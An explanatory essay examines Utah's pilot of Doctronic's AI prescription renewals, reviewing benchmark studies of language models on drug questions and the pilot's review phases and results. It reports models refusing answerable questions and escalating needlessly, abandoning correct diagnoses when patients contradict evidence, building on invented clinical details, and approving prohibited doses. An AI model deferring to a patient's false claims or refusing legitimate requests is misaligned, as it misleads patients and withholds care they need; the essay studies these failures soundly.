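Pavelle and Oskowitz also write that the United States will be short of 120,000 physicians by 2030, that the average patient waits more than three weeks to see a primary care doctor, and that the shortage of such doctors exceeds 60 percent. They cite no source for any of these figures. Taken literally, a 60 percent shortage would mean that the country has only four in ten of the primary care doctors it needs, and the essay doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. Access is worse in some places than others. Iowa ranks 44th among the states in its ratio of patients to physicians, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, and its governor agreed in 2025 to fund hundreds of new training posts for doctors.

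A three-week wait for an appointment is a reason to let patients renew prescriptions without one, but not yet a reason to remove the doctor. A doctor who works for an online service and reads requests as they arrive might add minutes or hours, not weeks. The founders' own telehealth clinic saves time with a doctor involved in every case. AI interviews the patient and writes the notes before the doctor makes a video call, and the founders say the clinic runs six to seven times more efficiently than a traditional practice.

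The price of a renewal also doesn't show how much removing the human check would save. Doctronic charges $4, which Medical Economics (2026) says is meant to cover identity checks and the retrieval of medical records. Patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. The price is low, but in the pilot's first months it included a review of every renewal by one of the company's doctors before it reached a pharmacy. The company may also have charged less than its costs, since it had raised $65 million from investors.

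A better argument is that automation would save doctors' time. Utah's press release says renewals make up roughly 80 percent of all medication activity. At one minute each, 10,000 renewals would take a doctor about 167 hours, or four working weeks. If she changes almost none of them, she could do more good by spending that time seeing patients.

### The missing error rate

Whether she would change any depends on how often renewals go wrong. To support their claim that a model does no worse than a doctor, the founders need an error rate for doctors, but neither their essay nor the licensing board's letter gives one.

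Buschman (2018), in *When Drugs are Wrong, Skipped or Make You Sick*, reports a widely quoted estimate by researchers at the University of California San Diego that "non-optimized" drug therapy costs $528.4 billion a year, equal to 16 percent of US health spending in 2016. Pharmacy Times reports that they also estimated 275,689 deaths a year. These totals combine doctors' wrong choices with patients' skipped doses and illnesses caused by the drugs. The researchers warn that other writers have widely misdescribed such estimates as the cost of non-adherence. It would be just as wrong to treat them as the cost of doctors' errors, and they don't show how many prescriptions in a thousand contained one.

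To set a useful baseline, independent experts could look for mistakes in a few thousand ordinary renewals that clinics had already handled and in the model's decisions on the same requests, without knowing which decisions were the model's. The sample would have to include busy clinics and clinics where staff renew prescriptions under a protocol. Comparing the model with an unhurried specialist would be unfair, because few patients have one handle their renewals.

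### What happens at a renewal

The licensing board says a clinician uses a renewal to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Software can do part of this, and Doctronic checks each request against a database of drug interactions. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News a harder example, in which a patient who comes for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash and the clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it.

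A doctor can also learn from a refill request. Suppose a woman asks for more lisinopril a month late. She has been taking it every other day because it makes her cough, and her blood pressure is still high. A doctor who asks about the delay may switch her to another drug. A doctor who doesn't know about the missed doses may raise the dose or add a second drug, a danger that the HHS Office of Inspector General's review describes. A system that renews the tablets on time would leave her cough and high blood pressure unresolved. This is why Scialli and colleagues recommend treating non-adherence as an opportunity to find out what is wrong with the treatment.

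A chatbot could also ask about the delay, and might do so more consistently than a tired doctor. But if it can only approve or refuse renewals, it has to pass the woman to somebody who can change her treatment. The quality of its questions therefore matters as much as its knowledge of drugs, and a test that compares its final decisions with a doctor's on tidy written cases may not measure how well it asks them.

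Still, the board overstates its case when it says that each refill requires reassessment. Doctors often authorise several refills when they write a prescription, and the pharmacy then supplies tablets for months without asking again. Some of the work at a renewal is also clerical, such as comparing the request with the original prescription line by line, which DrFirst's article describes doctors doing. The letter offers no evidence of how often doctors change anything at a renewal, and a renewal protects patients very little if nobody asks questions before approving it.

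Doctronic accepts part of the board's point in its own rules, which limit how many times in a row a patient can renew through its system so that patients still see a doctor periodically. For a stable patient on a statin, one proper review a year may well be safer than four renewals that a doctor signs in a hurry.

### When each argument is right

The founders and the critics can both be right, because the founders argue that humans can leave some tasks, while the critics' worries about grave errors apply most strongly to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor reviews 10,000 renewals of one drug. She delays 200 of them long enough for the patient to run out, and one such lapse in 500 does serious harm, so her delays seriously harm 0.4 patients on average. She also stops 20 unsafe renewals, a tenth of which would have done serious harm, so her reviews prevent two serious harms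 and patients are better off if she stays. For a safer drug, she might stop only two unsafe renewals and prevent 0.2 serious harms, while her delays still cause 0.4. Removing her would then be better for patients, even without counting the time she spends on reviews.

The benefit of speed also varies with the drug. Missing a statin for a few days probably matters little, because statins protect the heart over years. The HHS Office of Inspector General's review lists drugs that are more dangerous to miss, including those that control irregular heartbeats, because a lapse can lead to cardiac arrest. But mistakenly renewing such a drug can also kill. The drugs that are safest to automate are often those for which automation prevents the least harm, so the founders can't justify automation by citing the deaths from missed heart drugs together with the safety of renewing a statin.

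A list of approved drugs also doesn't show which patients are routine. Two men may ask for the same statin, but one feels well and the other has had muscle pain since last month, a known side effect that can be serious. The argument for removing the human applies to the first man, but the argument for review applies to the second, and in a fully automated system the model has to tell them apart.

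The AMA's Whyte fears a slippery slope from renewals to diagnostic tests. That isn't an argument against renewing statins, but the company does intend to go further. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that he could see AI prescribing for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections in the not-too-distant future. A patient with a sore throat has no earlier prescription to renew, so the model would also have to diagnose the illness, and a good record of renewing statins would be little evidence that it could.

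## How reliable language models are on questions about medicines

Doctronic's founders claim that on some narrow tasks a language model makes no more errors than the people it would replace. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover four tasks relevant to this claim: answering a question from the label, checking a prescription, calculating a dose, and judging a patient whose record is incomplete. Models have matched or beaten pharmacists at checking textbook prescriptions, but they often make mistakes on a question that might seem easier, whether someone can take another dose of paracetamol.

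### Answering a question from the label

A model given a drug's label only has to find the relevant passage and restate it. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this. The team, which included FDA staff, had a language model write 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels, and three FDA reviewers rated a sample to show which questions were worth asking. One question that passed was how food affects absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex. About 9,900 questions needed one section of the label and 3,400 needed two. The other 3,900 had no answer on the label, so the correct response was to decline. A language model graded the answers against reference answers, and no human took the test for comparison.

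On average, the models answered 22 percent of the single-section questions correctly from memory, 53 percent with the whole label in the input, and 79 percent when the researchers supplied only the right passage. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, scored 29, 54 and 82 percent. Its input contained the answer for both of the last two scores, so most of the difference between them probably comes from having to find one passage among several dozen.

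On questions that needed information from two sections of the label, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse when given the whole label (42 percent) than when answering from memory (45 percent). Excessive caution may explain some of this. The strongest models declined about 99 percent of the questions whose answers weren't in the label, but they also declined some answerable questions.

People who checked a sample of the questions that an automatic filter had kept would have rejected about one in five. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore be replies to faulty questions, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.2 gets nearly half of all label questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from the right passage to the whole label is better evidence, because the questions were the same.

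A developer could use retrieval to find the relevant passage of the label before the model answers. The top ten results from the best search method that Xiong and colleagues tried included 81 percent of the passages needed for single-section questions, so a service that relied on it would sometimes answer without the relevant part of the label. The passages that models cited matched the correct ones only moderately well, so a citation doesn't guarantee that the answer is on the label.

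*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) points out that some safety facts appear only on a drug's label, so a model without the label is at a particular disadvantage on safety. It also can't have learned about a drug that regulators approved after its training ended. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models on passages containing the names of such drugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, while small and specialised medical models did poorly.

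Patients' questions are often less clear-cut than questions about a drug's label. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 percent of 222 patient questions. Companies have since replaced all four.

### Checking a prescription

Someone checking a prescription has to notice that something is wrong, identify it and propose a change, without a question to start from. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) used training textbooks for clinical pharmacists to build a test of this, with 2,259 questions on 14 kinds of error, including wrong doses, duplicated drugs and drugs that the patient's condition rules out. They tested 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025, all now old. They also gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals,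 who had two hours and couldn't look anything up.

Fifty-one of these questions had one correct option. The best model, Grok 4, got 48 right, and the most senior pharmacists averaged 46. Ten questions had several correct options. The best model got eight of them completely right and the pharmacists got about two, but counting only completely correct answers exaggerates the gap. With partial credit, the pharmacists scored about 0.76 out of 1 and the best models just over 0.94.

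The other 39 questions are closest to a pharmacist's job. Each described a patient and a prescription, and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. An answer that named the wrong kind of problem scored zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the most senior pharmacists and 0.25 for the most junior group. GPT-4o averaged 0.23, lower than any group of pharmacists. The best models outscored the pharmacists, but their scores are still worryingly low for unsupervised use.

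The test format probably favoured the models. Pharmacists at work can open a reference book, and most specialise in a few areas, whereas the test covered heart disease, pregnancy, cancer and many other areas. Some of the textbook cases may also have been in the models' training data. When Yang and colleagues trained a mid-ranking model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 further cases, its score on the written questions rose by nearly 30 percent, making it the highest-scoring model. These cases also came from textbooks, so the gain could be smaller on prescriptions from an ordinary clinic.

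*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases and let pharmacists consult their hospitals' guidelines. The researchers adapted 91 prescribing errors from hospital records in Singapore and placed them in 40 invented patient files, typically with 13 medication orders each. Six pharmacists reviewed some files alone and others with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A correct answer had to identify the drug and the problem, recommend suitable action and pose no significant risk to the patient.

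The model alone caught 51 percent of the errors, the pharmacists alone 46 percent, and the pharmacists with the model 61 percent. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the study doesn't show that any arrangement was better than the others. Of the 29 errors that could have caused serious harm, the model alone missed about 14. The pharmacists caught 43 percent of wrong doses, a common kind of error, with the model's help and 52 percent without it.

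The model also raised many false alarms. The expert panel judged only 35 percent of the problems it reported to be real, compared with 52 percent for the pharmacists alone. In a fully automated renewal service, false alarms would mean refusing safe prescriptions or sending so many patients to a doctor that automation saved little time.

These two studies give the founders some support, since the best models did at least as well as pharmacists. But if models and pharmacists both miss half the errors in a difficult file, replacing pharmacists with models isn't obviously safe. A better comparison for Doctronic would be renewing a prescription for a single familiar drug, which neither study tested.

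Early tests of ChatGPT are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored close to pharmacists at answering questions about medicines (8.77 against 9.50) but far below them at reviewing prescriptions (5.23 against 9.90). *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, reports that ChatGPT was similarly weak when the same study tested it on complicated side effects.

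### Calculating a dose

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 questions about acetaminophen (the American name for paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The arithmetic is simple. The Extra Strength Tylenol label, for example, allows an adult two 500 mg caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. Two people independently used such limits and a written guide to sort the questions into permitted doses (74), prohibited doses (114) and questions that left out essential information or needed clinical judgement (42). They agreed on 222 of the 230.

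The researchers asked eight models each question five times and took each model's most common answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 44.8 to 62.2 percent. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6 percent. The table shows the three OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Permitted doses correctly approved | Prohibited doses correctly refused | Prohibited doses wrongly approved | Unclear cases recognised | Overall accuracy |
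|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.8% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.0% | 50.0% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 51.4% | 48.2% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 54.8% |

The oldest and newest models have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini approved nearly half of the prohibited doses, while GPT-5.6-terra approved about one in seven and mostly erred by treating clear questions as unclear. For a patient with a headache, having a clear question treated as unclear is annoying but much safer than having a prohibited dose approved.

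Wrong approvals vary in how dangerous they are. The general daily maximum for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg, but the Extra Strength label sets it at 3,000 mg. A model that used the general limit would break the benchmark's rules by approving an amount that many healthy adults could take safely. Approving a dose far above both limits would be more dangerous.

Kousar and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers. Telling the models to check the dose, the timing and any missing information made them more cautious but sometimes less accurate. Supplying the drug facts made them more accurate overall but more likely to overlook missing information. A developer who gives a model the label and sees its score rise might therefore not notice that it has become worse at identifying missing details, such as when the patient last took a tablet.

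GPT-5.6-terra gave the same answer in 93.6 percent of repeated runs but answered only 54.8 percent of questions correctly. Such consistent mistakes support the critics' worry that one error could reach many patients.

### Judging a patient from an incomplete record

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford about real patients. The researchers rewrote the cases so that nobody could identify the patients, and made ten versions of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. Software compared the models' advice with the ratings.

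The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing for any patient would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than following any of the systems. Many systems scored higher than the 101 generalist doctors who tried some of the cases, even when the doctors had a model's help.

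One patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Specialists considered the second plan dangerous, but it sounds careful, and a patient would have no way to tell.

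The percentages cover decisions about tests, referrals and follow-up as well as medicines, so they are not error rates for advice about medicines alone. They probably also overstate the omissions, because the grading software often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues say the scores do not show how often patients would be harmed in practice.

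They also added information to some cases so that the specialists could judge them. As a result, the benchmark reveals little about what a model does when a vital fact is missing. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that models are unsafe in exactly that situation. Their paper opposes autonomous clinical decision support and focuses on triage (deciding how urgently a new patient needs care). Eight of its 13 authors list a company, Atman Labs, among their affiliations, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest. Much of its evidence comes from other researchers' studies, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

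In one of these studies, models handled 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. They recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2 percent of cases when given a complete history, and in only 13.8 percent when given a fifth of the information. In another study, models identified the relevant condition in 94.9 percent of written scenarios, but the figure fell below 34.5 percent when 1,298 members of the public acted out the scenarios and described the problem in their own words. The models in the second study, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and neither study was about choosing medicines. But a prescription renewal can fail in the same way. For example, a system that never asks about side effects will renew a woman's lisinopril if she doesn't think to mention that her lips swelled last week.

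Language models sometimes abandon a correct judgement when a patient contradicts the evidence in the record. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, presented first as clean summaries and then with irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictions. On one set of 40 clean cases, five of the models got 39 right. When patients contradicted the evidence, GPT-5 abandoned 9 of the judgements it had got right, or 27 percent, while DeepSeek abandoned 6 percent. In one case, blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis when the patient insisted he didn't drink. A doctor who did the same might go on prescribing a drug that a damaged liver can't handle.

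Extra medical training didn't solve this in the one pair of models that Shen and colleagues compared. A medically trained version of the small model Qwen3-8B abandoned half of its correct judgements, compared with 27 percent for the original. The result may not apply to other models.

### How the answers go wrong

Fabrication appears to depend heavily on what the user writes. The strongest models in Xiong and colleagues' test declined nearly every question that the label couldn't answer. But a prompt may contain a false detail, such as a referral letter that mentions a patient's "lisinopril saturation index", a test that doesn't exist. In a study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models built on invented clinical details like this in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that models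 may also invent studies and treatments, which a patient may find hard to check.

Language models that rarely give harmful advice still leave out things patients need. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for omissions, and Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. Opus also did the main scoring, so its own low omission score needs independent confirmation. A typical omission with a medicine would be telling a man which painkiller to take with lisinopril without asking about his kidneys. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may encourage such omissions, because a short, vague answer contains few statements that could be wrong.

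Mistakes in arithmetic often come from applying one limit but not another. In an example from Kousar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The daily total was 4,000 mg, the general maximum, but each dose was double the benchmark's 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. Similar mistakes can occur with timing. Suppose a woman takes two Extra Strength caplets at 2 p.m., two at 8 p.m. and two at 2 a.m. By 8 a.m. enough time has passed since her last dose, but she has already taken six caplets, the maximum for 24 hours, and must wait until 2 p.m. A model that counts from midnight will include only two of those caplets and wrongly approve another dose.

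Replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name can also change a language model's answer. A question about lithium and Zestril should get the same answer as one about lithium and lisinopril, because Zestril is a brand of lisinopril. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Gallifant and colleagues whose title calls language models "surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks". This is a problem for a renewal service, since one patient's record may use the brand name and another's the generic.

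Models can also guess an answer from the form of a drug's name. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies such shortcuts in pharmacology. The ending "-pril" correctly marks lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, but many names are less helpful. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) concludes that models rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

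Models make some of these mistakes even about facts they can recall correctly. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. They then asked five models to write advice that treated the two names as different drugs. A patient might innocently make a similar request by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the advice every time, and Llama 3 8B did so 94 percent of the time. The larger Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 of 50 cases. Someone who believes that the brand and generic versions are different drugs may take both and double the dose.

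All five models are old, and simple changes helped. When the instructions allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the requests and explained why. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that it hadn't seen in training. It still answered 15 of 20 reasonable requests, so a developer would have to check that it didn't refuse too often.

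These improvements may not extend to false premises subtler than a mistaken drug name. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent when questions contained a plausible medical falsehood. Testers have also deliberately led medical chatbots to give unsafe drug advice, and *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that its safety training reduced unsafe answers by only about 3 to 5 percent.

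### What a better model fixes

Some of these failures shrink as models improve. In the dosing test, wrong approvals fell from 48.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 14.9 percent with GPT-5.6-terra, and the newer model was far better at identifying unclear questions. Accuracy on long labels improved much less. When given the whole label, GPT-4o-mini answered 51 percent of single-section questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 54 percent. The newest model in these drug tests, GPT-5.6-terra, dates from mid-2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Better models may well do the arithmetic correctly and handle brand names consistently, because the information they need is already in the question or in their training.

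A better model can't supply a fact that nobody has given it. If a man asks whether he can take another 500 mg of paracetamol and doesn't say when he took the last dose, medical knowledge alone can't answer the question. The same is true when the answer depends on a kidney test result held by another hospital. The system can ask the patient, retrieve the record or pass the case to a human, but a developer has to build and test each of these steps.

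Prompting a model to gather more history can lower its diagnostic accuracy, by as much as 11.3 percent in one study cited by Sivanathan and colleagues. But in a randomised study of 13,917 people, systems that conducted a structured interview before diagnosing did better than ones that let the user lead. This suggests that a renewal service should decide in advance what information it needs from patients for each drug. For lisinopril, that would include pregnancy, swelling, other medicines and recent blood tests. Patients may still give wrong answers, and GPT-5's tendency to rely on those answers over blood tests suggests that the system should get measurements from the laboratory where it can.

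### Why an exam score is not an error rate

Suppose a model scores 95 percent on a pharmacy exam. It's tempting to conclude that it will make 5 mistakes in every 100 renewals, but the exam's questions are a different mixture from the cases a service would see. If w is the share of cases of each kind and e is the model's error rate on that kind, then:

error rate in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The exam's writers choose its values of w to cover the subject or to make the questions hard. This choice can matter a lot, as Kousar and colleagues' test shows. About half of their questions concern prohibited doses. Suppose instead that of 1,000 questions from real users, 800 are about permitted doses, 100 are about prohibited ones and 100 are unclear. With the error rates in the table, GPT-4o-mini would answer about 761 correctly and GPT-5.6-terra only 538. But GPT-4o-mini would be more dangerous,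 because it would approve 48 prohibited doses, compared with 15 for GPT-5.6-terra. A useful safety test therefore has to report each kind of error separately and account for how much harm each does.

The values of e can change too. Patients leave out or mix up relevant facts that exam questions state clearly, or describe them in words that textbooks don't use. In Wu and colleagues' study, all the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of medical language models, which found that only 5 percent used data from real patient care.

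A model's training data may also have included the questions. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 70 percent of their cases private, a protection that exams based on published textbooks lack. To learn how prior exposure would affect scores, they gave two models the public cases and answers. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed this pattern.

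The choice of which cases to count can also raise a study's score. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a trial of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 percent of the 1,094 encounters where the system was sufficiently confident, and in 87.0 percent of the others. The higher agreement in confident cases is encouraging for escalation. But the study had excluded patients with several unrelated problems or an unclear diagnosis, whom a renewal service would most need to recognise.

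The exam also tests the model alone, but patients would use a whole service. That service could be safer than the model's score suggests if other software blocks excessive doses, or less safe if it relies on an outdated pharmacy record.

Evidence from actual use is more informative, though still hard to interpret. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but the model made a harmful recommendation in 7.8 percent of encounters. Almost half of these recommendations were for unsuitable medicines, which is roughly one encounter in 28. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result, but clinicians made the final decisions, so this doesn't show what would have happened without them. The Utah pilot, in which doctors at first reviewed every renewal, could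 provide similar figures for the task that Doctronic wants to automate.

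## The Utah trials of AI prescription renewal and prescribing

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions. Doctronic's trial is one of the office's projects. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in its title, this is the version the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, about ten weeks before the state announced the trial.

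### From request to renewal

Suppose a woman in Utah is running out of lisinopril, which is on the trial's list of drugs. She opens Doctronic's website, where the company must first tell her that she is dealing with an AI system, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. Then she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name is hers, and it turns her away if it can't.

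Next the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the system asks what she takes lisinopril for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her allergies, her other medicines, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests needed for the drug.

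The system then compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If they support a renewal, it sends her pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, subject to whatever review the trial requires at that stage. Complex cases and conflicting answers go to one of Doctronic's doctors. She and the pharmacist can each ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal. The system is not allowed to change her dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances.

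In theory, a patient renewing a prescription through Doctronic's system answers more questions than many patients do at an ordinary renewal. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. But most of the system's information about her safety comes from her own answers.

### The drugs and the phases of review

News reports put the number of drugs at 190, 191 or 192. The list attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 192. Becker's Hospital Review reported 190 in January, probably by rounding. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gave 191 seven months into the trial. By then the state had proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which would leave 191. In November, HealthDay's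 *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had dropped two drugs, so the current number may be 190.

The drugs on the list vary widely in risk. People can buy some of them, such as vitamin D and melatonin, without a prescription. Others, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Becker's reported that the trial excludes drugs for pain management, but the list includes ibuprofen and several other painkillers. A patient could therefore try to renew both lisinopril and ibuprofen through the service, and the system's interaction check would have to catch the combination.

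The agreement divides the trial into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor examines the case |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy, in every case |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | Everyone later | Afterwards, in 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

In phase three, 90 to 95 of every 100 renewals would be fully automated unless the system escalated them. Doctors would also analyse the escalated cases every quarter. Doctronic plans to have a language model check every conversation for errors, but this would not add human review of the fully automated renewals.

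Becker's, relaying a report in Politico, described a different arrangement, in which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the system handled that class autonomously. The agreement counts 250 patients across the whole system, and doctors would still review the next 1,000 afterwards. The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would make 2,250. With only 250 patients in all, there would be little more than one patient per drug on average, which raises the question of what 250 clean cases can prove.

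Practice may now differ from the original protocol, because the office's director can amend it in writing. In November, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described 250 reviews per group of medicines.

The agreement also sets no minimum scores for success, though it lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system. The state later told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Without a threshold, officials have to decide what counts as "consistent safety" after they have seen the results.

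### The study that preceded the trial

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a company study that Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote. The study compared the system with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the doctor's in 99.2 percent. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that these data convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

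The urgent care results are weak evidence about renewals. A patient in urgent care typically has a new complaint, such as a cough. A patient renewing lisinopril has taken it for months or years, and the doctor needs to find out whether anything has changed. Melanie Hall, a spokesperson for the department, blurred this difference when she described the company's data. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports her saying that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99 percent of cases. But the study compared treatment plans, and a plan for a cough may not include a prescription.

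Judging by the two percentages, the test of alignment also seems to have been easy to pass. The system and the doctor put different illnesses first in about 95 of the 500 cases, but their plans differed in only 4, so at least 91 cases counted as aligned despite different diagnoses. This can be legitimate, because many minor infections get the same treatment, but it means that a high rate of alignment is compatible with many wrong diagnoses. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the system superior in 36.1 percent of them. The proposal omits how often they judged the doctor superior.

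### Results from January to September

The state's figures for the first five months are more useful because they cover actual renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, for example because a patient needed new laboratory tests. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Doctors considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

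In 1,000 cases, these percentages would give 720 recommended renewals and 280 escalations. The first doctor would accept about 655 of the renewals and question 65, and about 193 of the escalations would be appropriate. Doctors would therefore see a reason for a closer look in about 258 cases, of which the system would have escalated three-quarters. Without a reviewer, the other 65 patients would have received their tablets before anyone obtained the missing information.

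Most of those 65 might have come to no harm, since wanting to see a potassium result is not the same as finding the drug unsafe. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had analysed the cases in which doctors and the system disagreed, and had rated them as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

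Unnecessary escalations would also make about 87 of the 1,000 patients wait for a doctor, who would then decide that the system could have renewed the prescription. The office considers this acceptable for a new system and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce the number. This caution is right while nobody knows how often the system's approvals are wrong, but it reduces the time that automation saves.

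Doctronic itself claims 97 percent agreement with doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. That figure seems to count any renewal that either of two doctors approved, with the second doctor seeing only the cases the first had not approved. This second review can only raise the agreement rate, because renewals the first doctor approved count as agreement and aren't checked again, even if the approval was a mistake. To find such mistakes, the second doctor would also have to review some of the approved renewals without knowing the first doctor's decision.

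The reviewers were the company's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Even a reviewer with no stake in the result would have trouble noticing a side effect that the AI hadn't asked about. The agreement rate therefore measures only whether doctors would make the same decision from the same, possibly incomplete, information.

Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events, and the state had no reports of serious safety incidents after three months. But the agreement requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient whose airway swells after Doctronic renews her lisinopril would go to an emergency department, where the staff might not know about the renewal. Calling every patient a month later would find more of these cases.

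The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained more recent figures from Doctronic's reports to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026 in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That would be about 2 percent if doctors reviewed 600 renewals, but they may have reviewed more or fewer. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the company's results for the state, which has not used an official auditor.

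These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, one might expect it to have completed about 1,670 of the 2,317 requests. Perhaps many people gave up partway, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, and weren't counted in the five-month percentages. The explanation matters for the argument about access, because a patient who gives up when she can't photograph an old label still doesn't have her medication.

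The trial is also much smaller than its founders expected. They told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system during its first year, but it handled 2,317 requests in nine months. That may be too few to reveal rare but serious mistakes.

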